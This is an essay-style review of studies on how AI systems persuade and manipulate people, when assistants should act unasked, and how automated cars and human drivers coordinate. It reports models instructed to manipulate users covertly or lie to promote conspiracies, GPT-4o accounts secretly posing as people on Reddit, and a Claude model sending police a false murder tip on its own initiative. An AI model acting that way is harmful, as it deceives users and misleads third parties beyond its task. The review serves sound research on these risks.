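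Campaigns spend a great deal on political advertising, even though its realistic effect on vote choice is less than one percentage point, according to the commentary in *Nature*. So if the hidden argument's effect of one percentage point is real rather than chance, it might be roughly as large as that of an ordinary campaign. That would be a small effect for eight weeks of deceiving people, but enough to matter in a very close election.

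### Signatures and money

Changing an answer in a survey takes little effort. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether AI models could persuade people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, models tried to get each participant to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. Signing required participants to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

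The conversation raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The effect on donations was much smaller. In the first experiment, they gave the organisation an extra 8 pence from a bonus payment.

Of the eight strategies tested in the second experiment, giving people information about the issue increased support for the petition the most but increased signing the least. It still raised signing by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the techniques raised it by 23.7.

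The correlation between the two kinds of effect was close to zero in both experiments. With only 15 conditions to compare in one and eight in the other, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation, so the effects may not be entirely unrelated. But a further analysis also suggests that they are largely separate. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. These supporters needed an occasion to act on what they already believed.

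*AI out-persuades expert humans* also measured donations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain how much good a gift would do, was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. But Linch notes that the canvassers were asking for fractions of a pound. Persuading someone to give 30 pence of survey money is very different from persuading them to set up a monthly payment.

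A third experiment on donations found no statistically significant effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Those who talked to the AI pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to a person and £30.40 for those who decided alone. Chance could easily have produced these differences.

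The experiment had only about 140 decision-makers in each group, so it doesn't rule out a real effect. Its results are consistent with AI advice reducing donations by as much as £10 or raising them by £1. Most participants also knew they would probably not win, so they could promise a generous donation without expecting to pay it.

The transcripts suggest that the advice made so little difference because the model usually went along with people. It affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Affirming both generous and thrifty people will not change the average donation much, though it may leave both surer of themselves, which donation size would not measure. The model had instructions to help with the decision, not to push for a donation, and it suggested an average of £36.70, almost exactly what the human advisers suggested.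 When the researchers had the model make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts.

Even unslanted advice can change behaviour when it steers most people in the same direction. For *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and divided them into four groups. One group learned the actual rate of past inflation, another talked to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes, a third did both, and a control group did neither. People mostly asked the assistant about their household budgets, and it generally recommended spending less. The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty about inflation and their grasp of economics largely unchanged.

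The assistant in this experiment seems to have influenced people by telling them how to act on a belief they already held. That resembles the petition result, although nobody had instructed the assistant to change anyone's behaviour. A tendency to recommend thrift might be good for most of these households, but if millions of people consult the same few assistants, it could also reduce spending across an economy without anyone having decided on that.

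### Assistants with instructions to mislead

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues had 233 people discuss a financial or an emotional decision with one of three AI assistants. One was neutral, one was told to manipulate the user covertly, and one was given the same kind of instructions plus a set of psychological strategies. People who talked to either manipulative assistant moved towards the worse options more often than those who talked to the neutral one.

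Few users noticed the manipulation. In the financial task, 13% of those with the plain manipulative assistant reported signs of influence, such as a suspicion that it had an ulterior motive. Of those whose assistant had manipulation strategies, 29% did, so the more elaborate manipulation was perhaps easier to spot. Each assistant had only about 40 users per type of decision, enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it precisely.

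Google DeepMind has since run nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Intelligibberish's *DeepMind Proved AI Can Manipulate You. Now What?* (2026) reports that these studies also found that a model could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour in public policy, finance and health.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Some talked to a model that argued against the theory, and others to a model that argued for it and was allowed to lie. Both models substantially changed average belief, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. People rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and said they trusted AI more afterwards.

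Truth had some advantages. Large changes of mind were more often toward disbelief, and a later correction reversed the effect of the lies. The model that argued against the conspiracy theory also had a large effect on what participants wrote in a mock social media post, while the model that argued for it had little. Someone can apparently come to find a conspiracy theory more plausible without being ready to repeat it in public, another case of opinion changing without a matching change in action.

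### Influence without a recommendation

An AI system may be able to change a person's decision without giving any advice. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take either a closed box alone or the box and a guaranteed dollar. The box held a larger reward only if a predictor had expected the participant to leave the dollar. Because the prediction came before the choice, leaving the dollar could not change what was in the box.

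When participants believed that the predictor was an AI system, the odds that they would leave the dollar were 3.39 times as high. For example, if 20% of people would otherwise leave the dollar, the odds are 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 3.39 raises the share to about 46%.

The effect also appeared in scenarios without boxes. People made the equivalent choice 11% of the time when nobody had predicted their behaviour, 27% when an AI system had, and 37% when a human expert had. So the effect is not unique to AI, and a trusted economist might have as much influence or more.

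Philosophers disagree about whether leaving the dollar is a mistake, so these participants were not necessarily foolish. But their belief about what a system could do changed their behavior, and it would have changed it just as much if the system had been useless. An assistant's reputation may therefore influence a person before the assistant has said anything. If a man believes his assistant can predict whether he will keep to a diet, he could give up because it predicted that he would.

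### Warnings, labels and lessons

A system can have a large effect on people's attitudes even when they are told it is trying to persuade them, so disclosure does not make it harmless. The conversation that disclosed this aim moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. That conversation also kept people on the subject, so the result doesn't show that openness makes persuasion stronger.

Labels have a similar weakness. In an experiment in which people chose an e-book from an online catalogue, marking a chatbot's suggestions as sponsored did not significantly reduce their effect. When researchers instructed the model to conceal its aim, hardly any participants detected that aim. A shopper who sees a label knows that somebody has paid for the suggestion, but she may still like the sound of the book, and she has no other recommendation to compare it with.

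A short lesson about AI persuasion may protect people more than a label on an AI's suggestion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some protection from teaching people beforehand. This fits older research on forewarning, in which psychologists found that people who expect an attempt to persuade them begin to think of counterarguments. A label beside a suggestion appears too late for much of that preparation, and it doesn't show people what to argue against.

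Making people harder to persuade does not always help them. The model used to argue against conspiracy theories also persuaded people, and a lesson that made them resist every argument equally would have left some of them with false beliefs. A good lesson makes people better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, and testing for this requires an experiment with both kinds.

People are also unreliable judges of whether they are being manipulated. In the lottery experiment, Maier and colleagues found that participants considered an adviser less manipulative the more it agreed with them, whether it was a person or an AI model. The woman with the café would probably not have found her flattering assistant manipulative.

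Restrictions on the model may work better than warnings to the user. When Costello and colleagues told their models to provide only accurate information, the models became much worse at promoting conspiracies. One of them, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote one. But whoever controls the instructions can remove the restriction, so it protects users better from an honest company's mistakes than from a dishonest company.

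### Why the results differ

The UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff helped to run several of these experiments, has reviewed two years of such work. Its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants and confirms that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing views in short text conversations. Because the institute is partly reviewing its own results, the experiments by Chen and colleagues at Yale are better independent support for large effects in surveys. Neither source contradicts the small effect of eight weeks of hidden argument, because the institute's claim is about short conversations, which a person has to be willing to have.

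Attention is probably the most important difference. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that reaching people is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 by chatbot and $100 by traditional campaigning. The saving is modest because a chatbot can make the argument almost for free but does little to get people to listen.

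AI systems can be persuasive outside the laboratory when people are already listening. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's users, sometimes while posing as people they were not, including a trauma counsellor. The readers weren't paid for their attention and didn't know they were in an experiment, but they were an unusual audience because they had come to the forum for an argument.

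Tadepalli finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside studies and concludes that the success in studies has not carried over. The lack of evidence deserves weight because many campaigns and governments would like to have such a tool. The conclusion is less certain, because an unused capacity would leave no evidence and hidden persuasion is hard to detect. Few people would have known about the Reddit accounts if the researchers had not disclosed them.

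The instructions to the model matter almost as much as attention. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models told to argue for a side had a large effect, while models that simply discussed the issue had no detectable effect, even though they had measurable political leanings. This helps to reconcile the experiments on donations, since the model that outdid the canvassers was meant to raise money and the one in the lottery experiment was meant to be helpful. An assistant's opinions may therefore be less of a concern than its instructions, which users usually cannot see.

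How much people change their minds also depends on the topic. A few minutes of conversation moved British opinions on assorted policies by about 9 points but moved American opinions of Trump and Harris by only 2 to 4. The scales are not identical, but a likely reason for the gap is that most Americans had already heard nearly everything about both candidates. Tadepalli cites a review of seven earlier studies in which AI was on average about as persuasive as people. Results varied a lot, mostly according to the model, the topic and whether the AI could hold a conversation. If new information is what persuades people, an assistant should have the most influence on questions its user has never considered, such as how to insure a café.

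The stakes in these experiments were low, since participants risked only an email address, some pence or part of a prize they would probably never win. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their results on petitions may not extend to decisions such as whether to get vaccinated. High stakes could make people more careful, so that they ask a friend or wait before deciding, but could also make them more anxious for advice and more inclined to follow whoever sounds certain. Household spending is the most serious decision in any of these studies, and the advice did affect it.

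No ethics committee would let researchers give half their participants bad advice about €60,000, so evidence about decisions of that size will have to come from unplanned comparisons. For example, a company might make its assistant less flattering in one country a month earlier than in another. The company would have the records needed to compare the two countries, but the woman with the café would not.

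## When the machine acts first

In nearly all the experiments on persuasion, people had agreed to talk to a machine before it tried to change their minds. In technology-initiated behaviour, by contrast, a machine starts something without a request at that moment, and people then respond or adjust. For example, a woman picks up her phone at half past eight in the evening to check the weather, and her assistant brings up her work email, which she hadn't agreed to that evening. She may respond only by reading the notice and putting the phone down.

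A machine can take more or less initiative. The table lists four things the assistant could do about the three messages and what the woman would have to do in each case to keep work out of her evening.

| Degree | What the assistant does | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Drafts replies only if she asks | Nothing |
| Offering | Shows her the drafts and waits | Read the offer and turn it down |
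| Acting unless stopped | Announces that it will send the drafts at nine | Cancel before nine |
| Acting without asking | Sends the drafts and tells her later, if at all | Write to her colleagues again, since she can't prevent it |

A system that only answers doesn't initiate anything. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, use three broader categories: reactive systems, which wait for a command; proactive systems, which alert or recommend but leave the action to the user; and autonomous systems, which act without confirmation. The last two rows would both count as autonomous, but they are listed separately here because an announcement gives the woman a chance to stop the replies if she sees it in time.

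Researchers mostly speak of "proactive" systems, but in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) argue that the word has no settled meaning. People apply it to simple reminders and recommendations as well as to systems that anticipate what someone needs. Initiation is easier to establish because it depends only on who acted first. For example, a car alarm set off by the wind initiates an interaction without anticipating anyone's needs.

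The words "at that moment" are hard to apply to an alarm clock, which rings while its owner is asleep but at a time he set the night before. It seems best to count an earlier request if it settled what the machine would do and when, which makes the alarm a delayed response. If his phone instead wakes him twenty minutes early because of heavy traffic on his way to work, the phone has chosen the time and so has initiated the wake-up, even if he welcomes it.

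A news feed mostly responds to requests. Opening the app is a request, but such a vague one that the software decides nearly everything the reader sees. So a machine can have a lot of influence without acting first. The same app does act first when it sends a headline to the reader's locked phone.

A chatbot that messages first is a clearer case, but people may still have requested part of what it sends. Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026), in *Having Lunch Now*, gave 12 graduate students a chatbot called PITCH for two weeks. It messaged them every morning to ask about their plans and every evening to ask how they had gone. The students had signed up for two messages a day, as they might set an alarm, but PITCH chose the questions.

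Finally, suppose a nurse sends a delivery robot down a hospital corridor, and it asks a visitor to step aside. The robot is carrying out the nurse's request, but the visitor requested nothing. Because the same behaviour can fulfil one person's request and initiate an interaction with another, the definition has to concern the person who must respond. The robot also fits the table badly, because the degrees describe kinds of help and the robot is not helping the visitor.

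### Horvitz's rule

A system that may act first needs a way to decide when. In 1999 the Microsoft researcher Horvitz set out a rule for this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* and built it into a program called LookOut. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want their calendar. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

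The rule is to act only if acting has a higher expected value than doing nothing. There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants help or doesn't, and the system either acts or stays silent. Each outcome gets a score between 0 and 1. For the woman's evening, the scores might be these:

| | She wants help | She doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant shows the drafts | 1 | 0 |
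| The assistant stays silent | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Silence still scores 0.4 when she wants help, because she can open her mail and write the replies herself. If *p* is the probability that she wants help, the expected values are:

- Acting: 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*
- Silence: 0.4 × *p* + 0.9 × (1 − *p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*

Acting and staying silent are worth the same when 1.5*p* = 0.9, so the threshold is *p* = 0.6. If there is a 50% chance that she wants help, acting is worth 0.5 and silence 0.65, so the assistant should leave her alone. At 70%, acting is worth 0.7 and silence 0.55, so it should act.

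The same calculation gives a general formula for the threshold, *L* / (*L* + *G*), where *L* is the loss from an unwanted interruption (here 0.9 − 0 = 0.9) and *G* is the gain from wanted help (here 1 − 0.4 = 0.6). The threshold rises when an interruption would do more damage, for example because the user is absorbed in something else, and falls when she is in a hurry and doing without help would be worse for her.

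Horvitz added the option of asking the user what she wants. Suppose asking whether she would like to deal with any work tonight scores 0.8 if she would and 0.6 if she wouldn't. The assistant should then stay silent if the probability that she would is below 43%, ask if it is between 43% and 75%, and show the drafts if it is above 75%. LookOut could ask such questions through an animated character, which made an apologetic gesture and disappeared if the user was too busy to reply.

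### Whose values belong in the formula

Suppose the assistant's provider earns more when people open the app more often. An unwanted interruption still has some value for the provider, because the woman may look around once she opens the app. So the provider scores that outcome at 0.6 instead of 0 and doesn't change the other three scores. The loss shrinks to 0.3, and the threshold falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or 0.33.

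On an evening when there is a 40% chance that she wants help, silence scores 0.70 and interrupting scores 0.40 by her own values. By the provider's values, silence also scores 0.70, but interrupting scores 0.76. Over a hundred such evenings, an assistant using the provider's scores would interrupt her every time, and about sixty of those interruptions would be unwelcome, even though its arithmetic was correct. If it used her scores, it would stay silent every time.

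Horvitz answers that the value should be value to the user. LookOut came with default scores, but users could replace them or set the thresholds themselves. This seems right for a system people use because it is supposed to help them. A provider can reasonably count its own costs and revenue when it decides whether to offer an assistant. But its revenue has no bearing on whether this woman wants her mail tonight, and if the assistant interrupts her only to earn revenue, it is advertising to her. Kaur, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents*, similarly warn that more time spent with a system may not mean its users are better off.

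Using her values is difficult because they may depend on when someone asks her. She might score an unwanted interruption 0 on Sunday afternoon, when she resolves to keep her evenings free, but 0.5 on a dull Tuesday evening. Sunday's score is probably the better one to use, because she gave it while thinking about how she wants to live, but she should be able to change it.

The probability estimate can also be wrong. LookOut kept learning by counting a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar soon afterwards. If the woman's assistant learns from her taps in the same way, it will count taps that its own offers produced, including those she regrets. Its estimate could then rise from 50% to 70% over a few months even if what she wants hasn't changed. The provider could check for this by withholding the offer on some evenings.

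Horvitz's rule also treats each decision separately. Ten apps could each meet a properly set threshold on the same evening and together ruin it, because each app's score is calculated as if the other nine were silent.

### Why it may matter who starts

A person has to give an unrequested message some attention before she can decide whether it deserves any. The woman can decline the drafts, but only after reading the notice about them. Better timing or a shorter notice can reduce this disruption but not remove it.

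Whoever starts an exchange also decides what it is about. Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026), in *(Computer) Vision in Action*, filmed a blind woman they call Laura looking for a stain on a blanket, once with a sighted volunteer who could see through her phone's camera and once with an AI voice agent that had the same view. The volunteer mentioned things as they came into view and adjusted the instructions as Laura moved. The agent never spoke up on its own about what the camera showed. Rudaz and colleagues think this is a serious handicap for an assistant, but they are not sure that designers should remove it. Remarking on something treats it as worth attention, so an agent that did so unprompted would impose its own view of what matters, and blind users would have fewer ways to check or resist that view. The study compares two short recordings of one person, so it can't show how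 common these behaviors are, but the argument doesn't depend on how common they are.

The same argument applies to the evening offer. The assistant brought up three work messages, but it could instead have mentioned that the woman's sister has a birthday tomorrow. Kalla's chatbot, which argued covertly, had to wait for users to bring up economic policy, but a chatbot that messages first can choose the subject.

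When a machine acts first, it also leaves the person to do the refusing. If a machine only answers, doing nothing keeps things as they are. If it makes an offer, the person has to decline or ignore it, and if it acts unless stopped, doing nothing counts as agreement. Refusing can be awkward even when it takes one tap. PITCH's evening messages referred back to what students had said they would do that day, so a student who had done none of it had to admit this, make an excuse or leave the message unanswered. Some students resisted or disengaged, while others took up the chatbot's suggestions or bargained over them.

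A machine that acts first can also be timed to act when the person is weak. Horvitz measured how long people looked at an email before they accepted help with it, and found that they took longer over longer messages. He used this to make LookOut wait until they were ready. Another company could use similar measurements to find when people are least likely to refuse. A phone's records of when its owner goes to bed and how fast she types could be used to estimate roughly when she is too tired to reflect.

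People can have all of these effects too. A friend who calls takes up someone's attention, chooses the subject, has to be put off if the time is bad, and may know exactly when that person is feeling low. But calling also takes up the friend's evening, which limits how many people she calls and how often, while a company can use software to send a million messages at almost no cost.

This difference is a better reason to limit how often machines may act first than to forbid it. Kaur and colleagues mention "interruption budgets" as one possible way to do this. If the assistant could interrupt the woman only three times a week, its provider would have a reason to save those interruptions for the evenings when she is most likely to want them.

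### How people react to help they didn't ask for

People can also take an offer of help as a comment on their competence. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this. In the first, 761 working Americans imagined preparing a presentation for a client. They read either that they had asked ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor for help, or that the helper had offered it unasked. They then rated how much the helper made them question their competence, among other signs of threat, and how willing they would be to accept the help.

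| Helper | Threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, asked | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague, unasked | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, asked | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT, unasked | 2.70 | 4.91 |

People found help more threatening when they hadn't asked for it, whether it came from ChatGPT or the colleague, but the increase was three times as large for the colleague. They found ChatGPT's help somewhat threatening even when they had asked for it. So the experiment gives little reason to think that initiative is a special problem when it comes from a machine.

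Harari and Amir conclude that feeling threatened makes people less willing to use unrequested help, but this may be only part of the explanation. In their data, each extra point of perceived threat went with a drop of 0.42 in willingness. ChatGPT's unrequested offer raised perceived threat by 0.33 points, which would account for a drop of about 0.14, but willingness fell by 0.52. The link could also run the other way, since people who dislike an offer for some other reason may describe it as threatening.

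The second experiment, with 571 people, used an imaginary PowerPoint add-on. Some participants asked it for help, some read that it offered to work on ideas for them, and some read that it had produced a draft presentation without asking. Threat averaged 2.47 among those who had asked, 2.93 among those who got an offer and 2.84 among those who got the draft, with no detectable difference between the last two groups.

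This result casts doubt on the common assumption that asking "Would you like me to proceed?" solves the problem. But in both versions the user could ignore the add-on, because nothing had gone to the client. In terms of the four degrees, the automatic draft was still close to an offer. If the add-on had emailed the presentation to the client, people would surely have minded more. The participants were also reacting to a few sentences about an imaginary situation. Someone who is short of time the night before a meeting may feel differently about a ready-made draft.

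In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, 50 people watched videos of a team meeting in which an AI system varied in how proactive and how competent it was. They generally gave better ratings for ownership of the work and for how meaningful the job was when the AI was less proactive or less competent. People may therefore dislike having a machine do too much of their job, whether or not it waits for instructions.

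A study of content feeds had more favourable results for assistants that start the conversation. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, gave 28 people a feed in which about 80% of the posts came from two or three categories, such as food and fashion. For half of them, an assistant described what the feed contained and offered options to click, such as more travel posts or a surprise. The other half had a chat window that displayed an offer of help and waited for a reply. People whose assistant started the conversation browsed 7.4 categories on average, compared with 4.1 for the others. They did not feel less in control, rating their sense of control 5.14 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.89 for the others.

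Xie and Qi call this an important null result, but with 14 people in each group, the evidence is weak. The figures are compatible with perceived control falling by about half a point or rising by a whole point. Each person used the system only once, and both authors have addresses at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese platform whose posts filled the feed.

The two groups differed in what they received as well as in who started. Only one got the description and the options, which might have helped just as much if people had asked for them by pressing a button marked "I'm bored". The assistant's way of starting was also gentle. After about twenty posts, a button appeared on the screen with a slight animation, and the assistant described the feed only when someone tapped it. We can learn little from this about a phone that buzzes at half past eight.

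The study does show a drawback of waiting for the user to speak first. A system that only answers is most useful to people who can already put what they want into words. Seven of the fourteen people with the ordinary chat window did not open it in the first five minutes, and four of those seven later said they hadn't known what to say.

The results may differ because a client presentation tests a person's competence and being bored with a feed does not. In Xie and Qi's earlier interviews, people said they would accept more initiative while idly browsing than while comparing products before a purchase. None of these studies tested the same kind of offer on both kinds of task, so this explanation remains a guess.

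### Did she consent when she installed it?

One defence of the evening offer is that the woman agreed to it. She installed the assistant, gave it access to her mail and allowed it to send notices, and she could withdraw any of these permissions at any time. This argument is good when she could foresee the behaviour. The students who used PITCH had little reason to complain that it messaged them twice a day, since they had signed up for that.

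The argument becomes much weaker when the behaviour changes or was never clear. By allowing notices about mail, she has not agreed to receive them whenever she is most likely to give in. Suppose she installs the assistant in January, and an update in March lowers its threshold from 0.6 to 0.33. Her permissions have not changed, but the assistant now interrupts her on evenings when it used to stay silent. If her consent in January covered that, it is hard to say what it would not cover.

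What she would lose by withdrawing also matters. If one switch controls every notice, she can stop the evening offers only by giving up the daytime drafts that she likes. She may keep the switch on because the whole package is worth having, even if she doesn't accept each part. Harari and Amir suggest letting people choose how much initiative a system may take for each task. Kaur and colleagues suggest telling people why the system is prompting them now. With such controls and explanations, leaving the evening offers on would be decent evidence of consent, at least from people who know that the controls exist.

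### When silence is worse

A machine that waits for a request can also fail people. Suppose the unread message is from the woman's daughter's school and may be about an accident on a class trip. Missing a real emergency scores 0, a timely warning and an undisturbed evening both score 1, and a false alarm, which is a small nuisance, scores 0.95. The loss from an unwanted interruption is then 0.05 and the gain from a wanted one is 1, so the threshold for interrupting is a probability of emergency just under 5%. By her own values, the assistant should interrupt her even if the message is probably not about an emergency.

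Rudaz and colleagues ask whether a voice agent for blind people should warn them, unasked, about a fast-approaching car. They leave the question open, but it is hard to think of a good reason for the agent to stay silent. The warning hardly imposes an agenda, because nearly everyone already wants to avoid being run over. An unrequested remark that the curtains look shabby might impose one, because the user may not care how they look.

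What people can reasonably expect of a machine also depends on what it has done before. If the assistant has flagged every urgent message for a year, the woman may reasonably have stopped checking her mail in the evening. If it then fails to flag the school's message, she will be worse off than if she had never had an assistant. Unlike the maker of a simple mail program, a company that encourages people to rely on its product in this way takes on a duty to warn them.

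This objection shows that the machine must sometimes act first, but it doesn't justify the offer at half past eight, because the three messages from work could wait until morning. A provider can set one threshold for emergencies and another for routine mail, so it can't cite the daughter's accident as a reason to interrupt someone about a spreadsheet.

### People who never chose the machine

All four scores in Horvitz's table count only the user's interests. If the assistant sends the drafts by itself, three colleagues who never installed it receive work mail at nine in the evening. Counting the nuisance to them might lower the score for wanted help from 1 to 0.8, which would shrink the gain to 0.4 and raise the threshold from 60% to 69%. If the colleagues were waiting for the woman's answers, counting their interests would lower the threshold instead.

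A machine that acts on its own initiative can affect people who have no connection with its user. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report, Anthropic had given the model the task of thinking up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information from the public. The model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might know something about one of the murders.

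Although the model was carrying out a very loosely defined task from Anthropic's point of view, for the police this was the highest degree of initiation, since the model acted without asking them and they learned of it only afterwards. Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). The police then searched the site's records and found the submission, which had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

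The tip therefore did little harm. The police had to look for it and answer for it in public, but it seems that no detective followed it up. If it had got past the spam filter, it might have taken up days of an investigator's time, and a family might have heard that there was finally some news. In their statement, the police said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

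No threshold could have justified this action, because nobody wanted a false tip, so there was no possible benefit to weigh against the risk. The police didn't consent to it either. They put a form on a public website to invite information from people who might have some, and that invitation doesn't cover made-up tips, whether a person or a machine sends them. The police also have fewer ways to protect themselves than a user does. The woman can switch off her assistant's notices, but the police would have to close the form or make it harder to use, which could also deter real witnesses.

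## When people should adapt to machines

The philosopher Sven Nyholm thinks that people should sometimes adapt to machines. His 2020 book *Humans and Robots* asks how people should behave around robots as well as how robots should behave around people. Most people would say that the machine should change in a case like that of the Philadelphia police. If the police had made their tip form harder to use because of one model's false report, they would have been adapting to a machine they never asked for.

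According to Durt's (2022) review, the book's general argument is that human minds, laws and moral ideas are not well suited to dealing with robots because they developed long before robots existed. This poor fit can harm people, so for their own sake, either robots must fit human minds or human minds must fit robots.

The argument leaves open whether people or robots should change. According to another reviewer, Morales (2023), Nyholm treats both as agents, in the basic sense that they pursue goals, and suggests that people may sometimes be the ones who should adjust. Whether robots are agents seems irrelevant here, since people also adjust to things that aren't agents, such as icy pavements. The history of the human mind may not matter much either. Durt and a third reviewer, Sand (2020), both doubt that Nyholm needs it.

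Durt also objects that adapting to a robot may only mean learning what that particular robot can do, not becoming like it. Someone who picks cables off the floor because her robot vacuum gets stuck on them has adapted in this sense. Nyholm, however, has proposed a stronger form of adaptation for traffic.

### Why drivers and automated cars misread each other

In mixed traffic, automated cars share the road with cars that people drive. Nyholm and Smids (2020) argue in *Automated Cars meet Human Drivers* that automated cars and human drivers differ in how they drive and in how they predict what others will do.

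Engineers program an automated car to find the best combination of safety, fuel use and travel time. It brakes gently, keeps to the speed limit and waits behind a cyclist for longer than most people would. Human drivers usually settle for driving well enough to get where they are going, and they break traffic rules in small ways.

An automated car predicts what a human driver will do from outward signs such as speed, acceleration and position on the road. Researchers don't yet know exactly which patterns in these signs indicate safe behaviour. Human drivers rely on years of experience with each other, and on improvised signals such as a wave, a look or a flash of the headlights. Neither helps much with automated cars, so drivers need a second set of expectations for them and have to switch between the two. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed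 traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, extend the point to pedestrians and cyclists. They add that cars from different manufacturers are likely to drive differently, so two sets of expectations may not be enough.

A wrong expectation can cause a crash even when nobody is speeding. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second, and a human driver follows one second behind, which leaves a gap of 14 metres. The traffic light turns amber and the automated car brakes. If the driver behind brakes just as hard after 0.7 seconds, she travels 10 metres before braking and stops 4 metres behind the car. But if she expected the car to drive on, as most drivers in her town would, she may take 1.5 seconds to react. She would then travel 21 metres before braking, 7 more than the gap allows, and hit the car.

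Early crashes were consistent with this. In 2015 there were just under 20 crashes involving automated cars, and most were minor ones in which a human driver rear-ended a slow automated car.

### Three ways to make them compatible

One strategy is to make automated cars drive more like people. A consultant to a Dutch government project suggested "naughty software" that would break the rules where many people do. Nyholm and Smids object that some human habits, such as speeding, are wrong and make a poor model. Mecacci and colleagues add the democratic objection that engineers who program a car to copy common offences in effect legalise them, although nobody elected the engineers.

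Companies have adopted this strategy anyway. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that the driverless taxi company Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". A Waymo manager said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. Tesla's *Article 39*, about its driver-assistance system FSD (Supervised), describes a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving. In Europe, Tesla also offers a "Speed Offset" function that lets the car exceed the speed limit. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in June 2026 a spokesperson for a Swedish transport authority expected Sweden to vote for EU-wide approval of FSD only if Tesla removed the function. The agency that represents Sweden said it was still deciding.

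Another strategy is to automate driving only partly and have a human driver handle the situations that cars handle badly. But people pay little attention when they have little to do, so they may not be ready to take over in time. Mecacci and colleagues also warn that manufacturers could use contracts to make drivers responsible for constant monitoring that hardly anyone can manage, and then blame them for crashes.

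The remaining strategy is to make people drive more like automated cars. A speed limiter stops a driver from exceeding the limit, an alcohol interlock stops a drunk driver from starting the car, and a collision warning shortens reaction times. Nyholm and Smids think others have neglected this strategy.

Mecacci and colleagues would combine the strategies by asking who should control each part of the traffic system. Under what they call "meaningful human control", a machine's behaviour has to respond to people's moral reasons, and at least one person has to understand the machine well enough to answer for what it does. A car responds to such a reason when it crosses a solid line to let an ambulance through, but not when it copies other drivers' habit of speeding.

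### The argument for changing human driving

The case for changing how people drive can take the form of a short argument:

1. Automated cars drive more safely than people do.
2. The differences between the two ways of driving cause crashes.
3. People could drive more like automated cars at little cost to themselves.
4. So people should drive more like automated cars.

In their article, Nyholm and Smids ask only that people take the idea seriously. Nyholm goes further in his book, which, according to Sand, defends mandatory speed regulation in ordinary cars.

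#### Are automated cars safer?

When Nyholm and Smids wrote, this was mostly a hope. The best independent evidence now comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. It compares human driving with about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in the same urban areas between 2021 and 2024. The researchers left out motorways and read the description of each Waymo crash to decide whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

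| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 0.46 | 1.18 |

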